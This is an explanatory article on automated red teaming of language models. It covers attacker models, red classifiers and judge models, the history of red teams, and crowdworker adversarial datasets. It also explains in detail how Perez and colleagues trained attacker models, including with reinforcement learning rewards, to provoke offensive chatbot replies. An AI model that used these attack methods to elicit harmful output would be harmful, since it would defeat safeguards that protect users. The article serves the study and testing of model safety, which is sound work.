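# Automated red teaming of language models with classifiers and judge models, and its overlap with safety benchmarking

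## What automated red teaming is and how its parts fit together

Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures. A person testing a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, might try to get it to produce an insult or somebody's phone number, and note what worked. In automated red teaming, one program writes prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and another flags the bad replies, so a tester can make hundreds of thousands of attempts and read only the few replies that were flagged.

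People built automated red teaming to search for faults that nobody had thought of. Its results are easy to express as the percentage of attempts that produce a bad reply, and researchers and companies now publish these percentages for several models side by side. People use safety benchmarks the same way, but a benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a fixed scoring rule, meant for repeated use and for comparing models. Much of the difficulty in interpreting red-teaming percentages comes from small choices about how the parts of the search fit together.

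### The loop

The system under test is the target model. An attacker model, called the "red LM" in early papers, writes an input called a test case, and the target model replies. A third program labels the reply as a failure or as harmless. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out these three steps, using x for the test case, y for the reply, and r(x, y) for the label. The label depends on both x and y because the same words can be harmless after one question and offensive after another.

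The labelling program is either a red classifier or a judge model. A red classifier is a model trained on labelled examples or a hand-written rule, such as a few lines of code that check a reply for a social security number. A judge model is a general language model that receives the reply with a written criterion and returns a verdict or a score. In practice, they differ in where the definition of "failure" comes from. A trained classifier learns it from examples that people labelled, so changing it takes new labels and new training. The definition a judge model uses is a paragraph of instructions that a tester can rewrite in minutes, so two teams using the same judge with different instructions may be measuring different things.

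Classifiers and judge models both make mistakes, and two rates describe how often. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that they label as failures, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that they label as failures.

If the tester only records the label, the run ends with a list of flagged replies. Sending the label back to the attacker model turns the run into an adaptive search, in which each new test case depends on the target model's earlier replies. The tester can give the attacker its earlier successes as examples to imitate, or train it with the label as its reward. In fuzzing, a technique from software testing, the program repeatedly alters known inputs and keeps the alterations that expose failures.

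The opposite of an adaptive search is a static test set, in which the test cases are written in advance and do not change in response to the target model. Anyone can turn the test cases from an adaptive search into a static test set by saving them and running them on another model.

Many testers start with a list of attack goals, which are specific harmful outputs an attacker might want, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals that the classifier or judge counts as achieved. One-shot success is based on a single reply per goal, while best-of-K success requires at least one of K attempts to succeed. For the same attempts, the best-of-K ASR is therefore equal to or higher than the one-shot ASR. The more informative measure depends on the threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what access and resources, and for what goal. For example, best-of-K is more informative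 if the attacker has a free account and time to try repeatedly.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs the loop once on its customer-service chatbot. The attacker model writes 1,000 test cases. The red classifier flags 40 of the chatbot's replies, and an employee reads those 40 and agrees that 30 are real failures.

The developers now have 30 inputs that produce bad replies, and they can rerun all of them after a repair. If 22 of the 30 concern users' religion, those 22 probably share one underlying fault. The ten false alarms are useful too, since they show what kind of harmless reply the classifier wrongly flags. For this work, it hardly matters whether the 1,000 test cases resemble what customers type, because a confirmed failure counts even if the question that produced it was odd.

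The chatbot's failure rate could be higher than 3%, because nobody has read the other 960 replies. Suppose the employee reads 100 of them, picked at random, and finds two more failures. Scaled up to 960, that suggests about 19 missed failures and a total of about 49, which would put the classifier's true positive rate near 61% and its false positive rate near 1%. These estimates are loose because the sample contains only two failures, and a standard 95% interval for the number of missed failures runs from about 2 to almost 70. Perez and colleagues regarded missed failures as worse than false alarms for this use, because a person can discard false alarms but never sees the failures the classifier misses.

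Suppose a buyer is comparing this chatbot with a rival whose maker reports 15 confirmed failures in 1,000 tests, half as many as this one. The buyer still can't tell which product is safer. If the makers used different test cases, the rival's attacker model may just have been weaker, or had no feedback to work with. Even if they used the same ones, test cases found by an adaptive search against one product are biased against it. The classifier may also miss more failures in one chatbot than in the other, for instance if it catches crude insults and one chatbot's insults are polite. The failures may also differ in severity, since fifteen leaks of personal data would be worse than thirty snubs.

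The buyer would also want to know how the rival answers ordinary questions. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that a model which gives the same evasive reply to every message is inoffensive but dull to talk to. Such a model would do well on a test that only counts failures.

Even if every label were right, the 3% would be the failure rate on prompts meant to provoke the chatbot, and customers mostly don't try to provoke it. To estimate how often it will fail in use, someone has to draw test cases from something like the traffic it will get. The loop doesn't do this unless its designer sets it up that way.

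### War games and tiger teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The phrase itself seems to date from the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet side. Micah Zenko said at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for his book *Red Team* that the earliest public use he had found was in a 1963 column about a Pentagon exercise. The exercise's red team, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called his devil's advocates, started from an end result and reasoned backwards to how it came about.

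The US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counted surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, because each challenges the plans of the organisation that set it up. It also noted that people had, and they still have, different views of what a red team is.

Computer security had its own version, the "tiger team" of experts who try to break into a system on its owner's behalf. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, reported on one such exercise for the US Air Force, which wanted to know whether Multics, a shared operating system, could safely hold secret and top-secret material side by side. They found ways in, and cautioned that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but "cannot prove their non-existence". They judged Multics significantly better than other systems of its day by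 comparing design principles. The number of holes a team happens to find would have been a poor basis for that ranking, for much the same reasons that it is a poor basis for choosing a chatbot.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI red teaming should follow this older practice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats it as a specialised branch of security red teaming, while Majumdar and colleagues criticise it for narrowing to a search for flaws in individual models.

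### People paid to provoke

In 2016, users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and the company took it down. Over the next few years, researchers began paying people to try to provoke harmful responses from chatbots before users could.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tested a classifier for offensive messages, the kind of filter a chatbot might use. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe. The workers searched adaptively, because the task was a game with two tries for each point and they could see what failed and adjust. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it and asked workers to try again. They collected three rounds of 1,000 messages.

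The pressure changed what people wrote. For comparison the researchers also asked workers simply to write offensive messages, with no classifier to beat, and then had annotators examine 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which. Profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and in none of the adversarial ones. Negation rose from 12% to 23% and figurative language from 11% to 19%. The starting classifier, which scored 83 out of 100 on ordinary Wikipedia comments, had learned to spot rude words, and the workers went around it. (The score is F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms.)

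The same experiment shows how badly an adaptive search can mislead someone who reads it as a comparison. Take two classifiers, one retrained on the first 1,000 adversarial messages and the other on 1,000 ordinary offensive ones:

| Test messages | Retrained on adversarial messages | Retrained on ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Round 3 | 32.1 | 12.3 |

The adversarially trained classifier was guaranteed to score zero on round 2 at any sample size, because a message counted in that round only if it had got past that same classifier. Round 3 workers had to beat a later version instead, and the ranking reverses. Each round's test portion held only about 100 offensive messages, so the other scores are rough.

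Xu and colleagues had people attack the chatbot itself instead of the filter. For their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and tried to draw it into saying something unsafe. They tagged each reply with their guess at what share of the population would find it unsafe, from almost nobody to more than half, and three other annotators then checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 dialogues, with 78,874 utterances from both sides. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots, so the workers found roughly 10,000 failures by hand.

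The researchers wanted the conversations mainly as training data for better safety classifiers, but they held some back as a "static evaluation test set". *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) took 180 examples from the collection, ran them on several chatbots and scored the replies with automatic tools. For most of the chatbots, the share of flagged replies was higher on these examples than on milder inputs. So by 2021, a year before Perez and colleagues had a language model write the test cases, conversations in which people had tried to make particular chatbots fail were already being used as a benchmark for other chatbots.

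### Why automate

Collecting ten thousand failures took several thousand long conversations and a second round of labelling. The failures came from the chatbots of 2020, so testing a new model requires new conversations. Perez and colleagues said they turned to a language model because human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases.

Lack of variety is probably the more serious of those limits. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, people who wanted an offensive reply tended to be offensive themselves or to ask inappropriate questions, and more than 42% of the dialogues contain at least three such messages. Testers who work this way could easily miss a fault that appears only when the user is friendly. The tester instructions in *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google dialogue model, restricted variety in other ways. They limited conversations to English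 and to at most ten exchanges, and told testers to try to provoke an unsafe reply in each exchange, being as "creatively provocative as possible". The results of such sessions also depend heavily on the tester. *What is Red Teaming?*, a 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that the results of manual probing vary with the prober's creativity.

Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that organisations owe red teamers much better mental-health support than they get, as a matter of workplace safety, and Majumdar and colleagues list psychological harm among red teaming's known problems. Automation takes over some of the work, but people still have to read the flagged replies.

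A language model can keep writing test cases for as long as the computing budget lasts. Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions for a single target model, far more than any team could ask or check by hand. They used a red classifier to check the results, and trained it on conversations labelled by Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers.

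## What definitions and surveys of practice show about the term

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on red teaming that used the experiment Perez and colleagues had published in February 2022 as one of four examples. The Forum wrote that there was "a lack of clarity" on how to define the term for AI, and defined it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". All four examples fit this definition, but they differ in who did the testing, what they tested and whether the testing produced a numerical result.

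### Four exercises under one name

Microsoft's example began with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. More than 20 Microsoft specialists from fields such as law, policy and security explored the model without any of the company's safeguards, looking for as many kinds of risk as they could. Later, more than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat, the product Microsoft was building on GPT-4, in weekly sprints on particular features and risks. Microsoft used the failures found in these sprints as "seeds" for measurement datasets, but did not consider the sprints a substitute for measuring risks at scale.

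OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to education, to test GPT-4. They tested early versions and versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI summarised the results in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, and described the exercise as qualitative and not comprehensive.

In Google DeepMind's example, Perez and colleagues used programs to test a chatbot built on the language model Gopher. According to the Forum, about 500,000 questions drew offensive replies, but that seems to be the total number of questions asked.

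Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts testing whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. It taught the experts how to get round the model's safeguards and gave them an interface without the monitoring it applies to the public. Anthropic argued that a model would have to give precise and reliable information across many tasks to cause real-world harm, so a single alarming reply is not enough. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, counted each offensive reply as a failure. Testers using the two standards could therefore disagree about whether the same transcript shows a failure.

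Of the four exercises, only Google DeepMind's produces a failure rate as part of the red teaming itself. Microsoft and Anthropic both measured afterwards, with tests that drew on what the red teamers had found, and Anthropic said it wanted a standard process so that people could meaningfully compare models. The difference is probably because Google DeepMind's exercise is the only automated one. Its classifier labels every reply, so the failure rate can be calculated directly from the labels, whereas experts can easily spend six months on a model and finish with a long memo but no count of their attempts.

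The companies supplied these examples themselves, so the examples are better evidence of what companies were willing to call red teaming than of what they usually did.

### Definitions side by side

A later brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, lists benchmarks and red teaming separately. Benchmarks apply standardised criteria, so others can replicate the results and compare them over time and across models. Red teaming is usually adversarial, with testers behaving like a particular attacker. The Forum considers it good for exploring new risks, which evaluators can then measure more systematically.

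The entry on red teaming covers finding risks, but it also overlaps with the role of benchmarks by including "measuring for residual risk", the risk that remains once a developer has added safeguards. The Forum's classification of tests by purpose adds to the overlap. Tests for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, come under "safeguard evaluations". The Forum expects developers to automate these more often than tests of raw capability, to make results reproducible and comparable between models. Those are the same qualities that distinguished benchmarks from red teaming in the definitions. An automated jailbreak test therefore uses the method of red teaming for a purpose close to that of benchmarking.

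The US government adopted an official definition in the same month as the Forum's first brief, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as structured testing for weaknesses in an AI system, "often" under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Under this definition, dedicated red teams using adversarial methods do the testing "most often", so work by other people or with other methods can also count.

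The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the order's definition was broad. Traditional security definitions, including the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), centre on imitating an attacker who targets an organisation's defences. Under the order, testing could count as red teaming without any simulated attacks.

The wording had legal force until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society, notes that the order required developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, to red team them and share the results. The results would be assessed against standards that NIST was to write.

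Singh and colleagues also read the EU AI Act, which the member states' governments formally adopted in May 2024, as a red-teaming mandate. The mandate applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. As part of evaluating such a model, they must disclose their adversarial testing measures.

| Definition | Must it be adversarial? | Who does it? | Model or whole system? | Must it yield a measurement? |
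|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 brief | Not stated | Left open; the examples include experts and a language model | Systems and products, including data and infrastructure | No, but it guides later measurement |
| Frontier Model Forum, later taxonomy | Usually | Often human experts, sometimes programs | Either | No, but it can measure residual risk |
| Executive Order 14110 | No, though it mostly is | Mostly dedicated red teams, often with the developer | System | No |
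| NIST's security definition | Yes | A team acting as the attacker | An organisation's security as a whole | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Left open; the developer answers for it | Model | No, but the developer must disclose its testing measures |

Suppose a company runs a fixed list of hostile prompts through its model and reports the percentage that draw harmful replies. This would plausibly count as red teaming under the executive order, since it is a structured effort to find flaws. In the Forum's taxonomy it looks more like a benchmark. A security professional using the traditional definition would object that nobody has imitated an attacker, who would try something else after a prompt failed. None of the five definitions requires the company to produce this percentage or gives grounds for denying that it is a red-teaming result.

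Some practitioners define red teaming in contrast to benchmarks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, describes the aim as going beyond safety benchmarks for models by imitating real attacks on complete systems. Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly, as a critical thinking exercise for testing whether a proposed solution to a complex problem is sound. On that view, the manual and automated tests that technical staff run are only part of red teaming.

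Red teaming can test a model alone or the whole system built around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both, because developers often put safeguards around a model and the public rarely uses the model without them. The failure rate for the bare model can therefore be much higher than the rate for the product. It can also be lower, if the product gives the model tools or data that create new ways to fail. Two companies could each publish a "red-teaming result" when one tested a model and the other tested a product.

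### What people do under the name

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied both definitions and practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They analysed six red-teaming exercises found through reports and news stories, and classified 104 research papers. They also read the comments that companies, civil society groups and members of the public sent to NIST when it asked for advice on carrying out the executive order.

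Four of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined are the ones in the Forum's brief, so the two documents are not independent evidence. The other two are an earlier Anthropic project with crowdworkers and a public event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, in August 2023. Across the six, they found three kinds of tester: handpicked experts, crowds, and language models.

The kind of tester affected what the exercise could find. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to provoke. In two of the other exercises, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release. Language models can keep testing without tiring, but they need a trained classifier to check the replies. Feffer and colleagues point out that the classifiers were trained on existing collections such as Bot-Adversarial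 Dialogue, which cover only certain types of offensive reply.

Developers disclosed little about the six exercises. They published specific examples of bad behaviour for three, and a full set of attacks for only one, in which Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks. Anthropic released these to help people test other models, and like the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, they could be used as a static test set. Nobody reported the complete cost of an exercise, which makes it hard to judge whether a short list of failures reflects a safe model or a small budget.

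All six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. This may be because the problems were fixable. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicting interests also contribute, since an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and an external team that would recommend it often lacks the power to block it.

A survey of 104 papers grouped them by method. In the largest group, with 42 papers, AI systems helped with the work, typically by writing test cases or finding errors in another model's output. In another 14, a search process kept altering a prompt until the model failed. People did the probing and judging by hand in 20, and the remaining 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as the training data. The first two groups are the closest to automated red teaming and make up just over half of the papers.

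The group of 42 includes papers that use language models to build new benchmarks, one of which tests for refusals of harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that researchers had described all these approaches as red-teaming. They had searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", and their list includes *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark for toxic text from before the term had caught on for language models. Their counts are good evidence that researchers use many methods to look for failures, but weaker evidence about which of those methods the researchers would call red teaming.

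The papers also differ in what they count as harm. Feffer and colleagues separated "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what qualifies and how bad it is, from "consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, where they agree. They classed 69 papers as dealing only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive risks, 14 with both and two with neither. So in about two-thirds of the papers, whether a reply counts as a failure depends on a contestable definition of harm. Success rates that two research groups report for eliciting "harmful" replies may therefore not be comparable.

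Assumptions about the attacker varied just as much. Perez and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only send prompts. Other researchers assumed an attacker who could tamper with the training data, or who had enough computing power to search for strings of text that break a model's defences.

The comments to NIST were partly lobbying by organisations that wanted to influence future guidance, but companies and civil society groups agreed that the order's definition was vague. Google complained that people use the term as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing. Several organisations asked NIST to distinguish red teaming of models from red teaming of systems. OpenAI said it would red team ChatGPT again when it changed the interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

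Google wanted external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while Mozilla and other civil society groups wanted independent testers involved throughout. A loose definition of red teaming suits a company that would prefer to do the work itself, because the company can meet it without involving outside testers.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every AI safety concern "verges on security theater". They proposed a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, covering the threat model, the testers' resources, the criteria for success and the fixes that follow. They also wanted reports to name significant risks the team knew it had not tested.

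Two of their questions, what the standard of comparison is and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise, are ones people normally ask about a benchmark. Making red teaming more like a benchmark has a drawback, because a developer who expects a published score has a reason to give testers less help. Feffer and colleagues cite a similar warning from Wood and Duggan (2000), who wrote about computer security that red teaming "is not an audit" and that if people treat it as one, they may share less about their vulnerabilities.

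### What practitioners say

People in the field strongly support red teaming but disagree about what it is. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, which Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that AI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. These respondents could have had different exercises in mind.

The same problem came up at a workshop on 12 September 2023, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience organised to inform the UK government before its AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants from government, industry, academia and charities found the term "loosely used" and wanted a shared taxonomy first. They regarded red teaming as one tool for managing risk and thought that legal mandates should focus on broader approaches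 rather than a specific method.

The participants also said red teaming is poor at identifying unknown risks. The Forum's taxonomy, by contrast, recommends it for exploring new risks, and a cybersecurity practitioner identified as "Will" told Singh and colleagues that red teams are for finding what an organisation hasn't considered.

Part of the disagreement may be about the word "unknown". A red teamer can discover an input that nobody expected to produce an insult, because anyone will recognise the insult when it appears. A harm that nobody has thought to look for, or one that builds up over months of use, is much harder to spot in a test session. Automation helps find unexpected inputs but does little to reveal unrecognised harms, because a classifier flags only the kinds of failure its makers thought to label.

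Singh and colleagues' study has the most detail on how practitioners think. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events, observed three public events and surveyed the literature. The study's partner organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped host the DEF CON event, so the researchers were not neutral observers of it. The 26 interviews can show which views exist, but not how common they are.

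They describe most red teaming of generative AI as four steps: assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce the problems and test future models. The last step can serve as a basic benchmark, because developers who reuse a test on a new model can compare the results with those of the previous one.

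Some interviewees want to restrict what counts as red teaming. Will argued that much of what AI companies call red teaming is scanning for ordinary problems that they should have checked for before release. Others prefer to leave the definition open while people experiment, including hobbyists who share jailbreaks on social media. OpenAI has admitted using the term inconsistently. In the GPT-4 system card, it called for clearer terminology but, for simplicity, also applied "red teamers" to everyone doing stress testing and boundary testing.

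The interviewees also explained why they don't rely on benchmarks alone. People can type anything into a generative model, and it can produce almost anything in reply. Its developers don't fully know what was in the training data and can't foresee every use. Anyone who can write a sentence can try to attack the model. An industry practitioner identified in the study as Pravin doubted that the quality of open-ended output can always be expressed as a number.

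Jasmine, who works on AI safety in industry, said that red teaming makes up for the lack of good evaluations for generative models. "Red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent," she told the researchers. Her company has other evaluations, but it considers red teaming one of the more faithful ones. This is one person's account, but it suggests a plausible reason people read red-teaming results like benchmark scores. If developers turn to red teaming because they don't trust their benchmarks, they will use it to answer the questions they used benchmarks for, such as whether the new model is safer than the old one.

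Answering those questions requires an agreed definition of failure, and the interviews show how informal that definition can be. Emily, another industry practitioner, defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". That definition works well for a person reading one reply, but automating it requires somebody to decide which humans the classifier or judge model should agree with. Singh and colleagues stress that these are judgements about norms and values.

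### Attempts at a standard

A formal definition may eventually come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They have a project for a technical specification on red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. A technical specification is not a full international standard. This one is planned to include terminology, methods for planning and running an assessment, and procedures for reporting findings. It is supposed to apply to all types of AI systems and to align with existing software testing standards where appropriate.

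ISO and IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025, and its entry lists no later stage. The corresponding German entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, still gives only a planned document number. Companies and regulators have no published text to adopt.

Other parts of the series are further along. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a general overview of testing AI systems, came out in November 2025. A working group has also drafted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on assessing the quality of systems that generate text from text prompts. The draft treats red teaming as one method of quality assessment and builds on the unfinished red-teaming specification. If the final version keeps this approach, the standard will officially make red teaming part of a broader quality assessment, which is closer to Jasmine's use of the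 term than to Will's.

US policy language has shifted towards benchmarks. The 2023 executive order used "red-teaming" eight times. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that instead calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, as JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies which take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Officials could therefore see both a benchmark score and a red-teaming report for the same model.

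Even if everyone adopted the same definition, it would still be unclear which kind of testing finds more failures. Feffer and colleagues observed that in all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. That is a good reason to keep red teaming, but a poor basis for ranking the methods, because the developers had not given each method the same time and money, and nobody knows what the red teams missed. A fair comparison would run different methods against the same target model, with equal effort and one rule for deciding what counts as a failure. Perez and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind in 2022, between questions generated by a language model and questions written by people.

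## The first experiments with a generated test set and a red classifier

The 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, as both the chatbot and the attacker, with a different prompt for each. The chatbot's prompt, placed before each conversation, described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and showed it answering a user.

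Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, explained this choice in the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022). A good attacker needs information about its target, and a model that attacks itself has that information automatically. In one test, the attacker generated a request for the email address of a particular person or organisation, which the target had memorised. Irving expected testers to add other attackers later, for variety.

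The red classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, that the researchers trained further on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations. It used the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the latest message was offensive. The researchers counted a message as offensive if that probability was 0.5 or higher.

They chose this classifier over the one Xu and colleagues had trained on the same collection because its F1 score was much higher (87.5 against 80.8). The higher score probably doesn't mean that it is a better classifier. The two have almost the same accuracy (84.5% and 85.1%), and their F1 scores are probably for different classes, one for safe messages and the other for offensive ones. Given these accuracies, the first F1 score must be for a class that makes up at least 54% of the test messages, and the second for a class that makes up at most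 46%.

The training data also biased the classifier. A crowdworker always spoke first in those conversations, so the provocative messages fell on odd-numbered turns, and the classifier learned to flag messages on those turns more readily. It flagged 3.5 times as many opening questions from the attacker as replies from the target. To correct for this when scoring questions, the researchers added "Hello" as the first turn, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn.

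### Four ways to write a question

The simplest method is zero-shot generation, in which the attacker gets no examples. The researchers gave it the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write the first entry. They repeated this with random sampling until they had 500,000 different questions. The target's answers did not influence later questions, so this was not yet an adaptive search.

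Stochastic few-shot generation puts five of those questions into the list as examples, and the attacker continues the list with similar ones. Questions that got offensive replies are more likely to be drawn as examples. The chance of drawing a question is proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T is a setting called the temperature. The researchers used T = 0.1. Questions scored 0.9 and 0.1 then have weights of e⁹ and e¹, so the first is e⁸, or about 2,981, times as likely to be drawn on any given draw. At T = 1 it would be only 2.2 times as likely.

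The weighting has to be steep because failures were rare. Of the 500,000 zero-shot questions, 18,444 led to a flagged reply. Suppose for simplicity that these all scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1. About 8% of draws would then pick a question that had led to a flagged reply at T = 1, compared with about 99% at T = 0.1.

For the supervised method, the researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn flagged replies. They trained on 90% of these questions, and made only one pass through them to keep the attacker's questions varied.

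Reinforcement learning starts from that trained attacker. The attacker writes a question, the target replies, and the attacker receives a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's score. The reward is about 0.1 for a score of 0.1, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, so it keeps growing as the score approaches 1. If the attacker's output has no question mark, the reward is −3. Irving told Filan that the team reused its code for training models on human preferences, with a little tuning and a different reward.

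The surest way to earn a high average reward is to find the best question and repeat it. To discourage this, the researchers penalised drift from the starting model. They measured drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. Training minimises α times the penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement-learning loss, and they tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

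Small differences between those three settings can produce very different attackers. If training reaches its optimum, the attacker writes each question with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(reward × (1 − α)/α). The probability of a question scored 0.9, relative to one scored 0.1, then rises by a factor of 27 at α = 0.4 and about 168 at α = 0.3. The few-shot method uses the same kind of weighting, with a temperature in place of α.

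### Difficulty against variety

Perez and colleagues compared the methods on difficulty (the share of questions that drew a flagged reply) and variety. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which adapts BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. BLEU is based on the share of word sequences in one text that also occur in another, calculated separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words.

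The questions "What is your favourite film?" and "What is your favourite song?" share four of five words, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word runs. The geometric mean of those shares is 0.67, so the BLEU score is 67 out of 100. For Self-BLEU, the researchers compared each question with 1,000 others from the same method and kept the highest score. A high Self-BLEU means the attacker keeps writing nearly the same thing. Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, so "Which movie do you love most?" would score zero against the question about films because they have no words in common, even though they ask much the same thing.

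For reference, the researchers also put the 2,598 opening questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection to the chatbot.

| Source of questions | Replies flagged | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
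| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Among the automated methods, the more difficult a method's questions were, the less varied they were. At α = 0.3 the attacker drew a flagged reply more than 40% of the time, but most of its questions were variations on one successful theme, and 78% contained the word "invisible". The methods ranked in the same order on three other measures of variety. One of these, the share of distinct three-word runs, fell from 70.5% for the zero-shot questions to 23.3% for this attacker's.

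Perez and colleagues see a use for both varied and difficult questions, since varied ones cover more cases and difficult ones imitate a determined adversary. A developer looking for faults to repair would probably learn more from the zero-shot questions, even though only 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, because a thousand similar questions may all expose the same fault.

The trade-off is less strict than it looks in the table. The researchers repeated the first two methods with a much smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher. As they lowered T from 1 to 0.001, the share of flagged replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed at about 33. The questions still changed in a way that Self-BLEU doesn't measure, as the share that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%.

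The small attacker's results also weaken Irving's argument for having a model attack itself. Its zero-shot questions drew flagged replies 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the large attacker's, and were more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 32.5. But both attackers came from the Gopher family, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker from another developer.

### How fair was the comparison with people?

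At α = 0.4, the questions generated with reinforcement learning were roughly as difficult and varied as the crowdworkers' questions. Perez and colleagues concluded that their generated questions "compare favorably" with the human ones.

The crowdworkers were at a disadvantage, however. They had written their questions for other chatbots, as openings to 14-turn conversations, and had never seen a reply from this one. The attacker model was trained against this chatbot, and the classifier that supplied its rewards also scored the final results. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that a language model with feedback can match people who have never interacted with the target.

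Crowdworkers and language models found different kinds of failure. The classifier flagged 3.7% of replies to the zero-shot questions, and inoffensive questions accounted for 3.1 of those 3.7 percentage points, or more than four-fifths. It flagged 11.7% of replies to the crowdworkers' questions, and inoffensive questions again accounted for 3.1 points, about a quarter. Zero-shot generation was therefore much better at isolating failures that a polite user could encounter.

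The researchers also listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to appear in a flagged reply and found that 37 of them never occur in the crowdworkers' conversations. They take this as evidence that automated red teaming finds failures that people don't. Some of the difference may be due to the crowdworkers talking to different chatbots.

### From flagged replies to repairs

The chatbot gave 18,444 bad replies, too many to fix by reading them one at a time, so the researchers sorted the questions behind them into 100 clusters by the average meaning of their words. The chatbot tended to play along when a question invited it to imagine doing something wrong, and it turned vulgar when asked about embarrassing moments.

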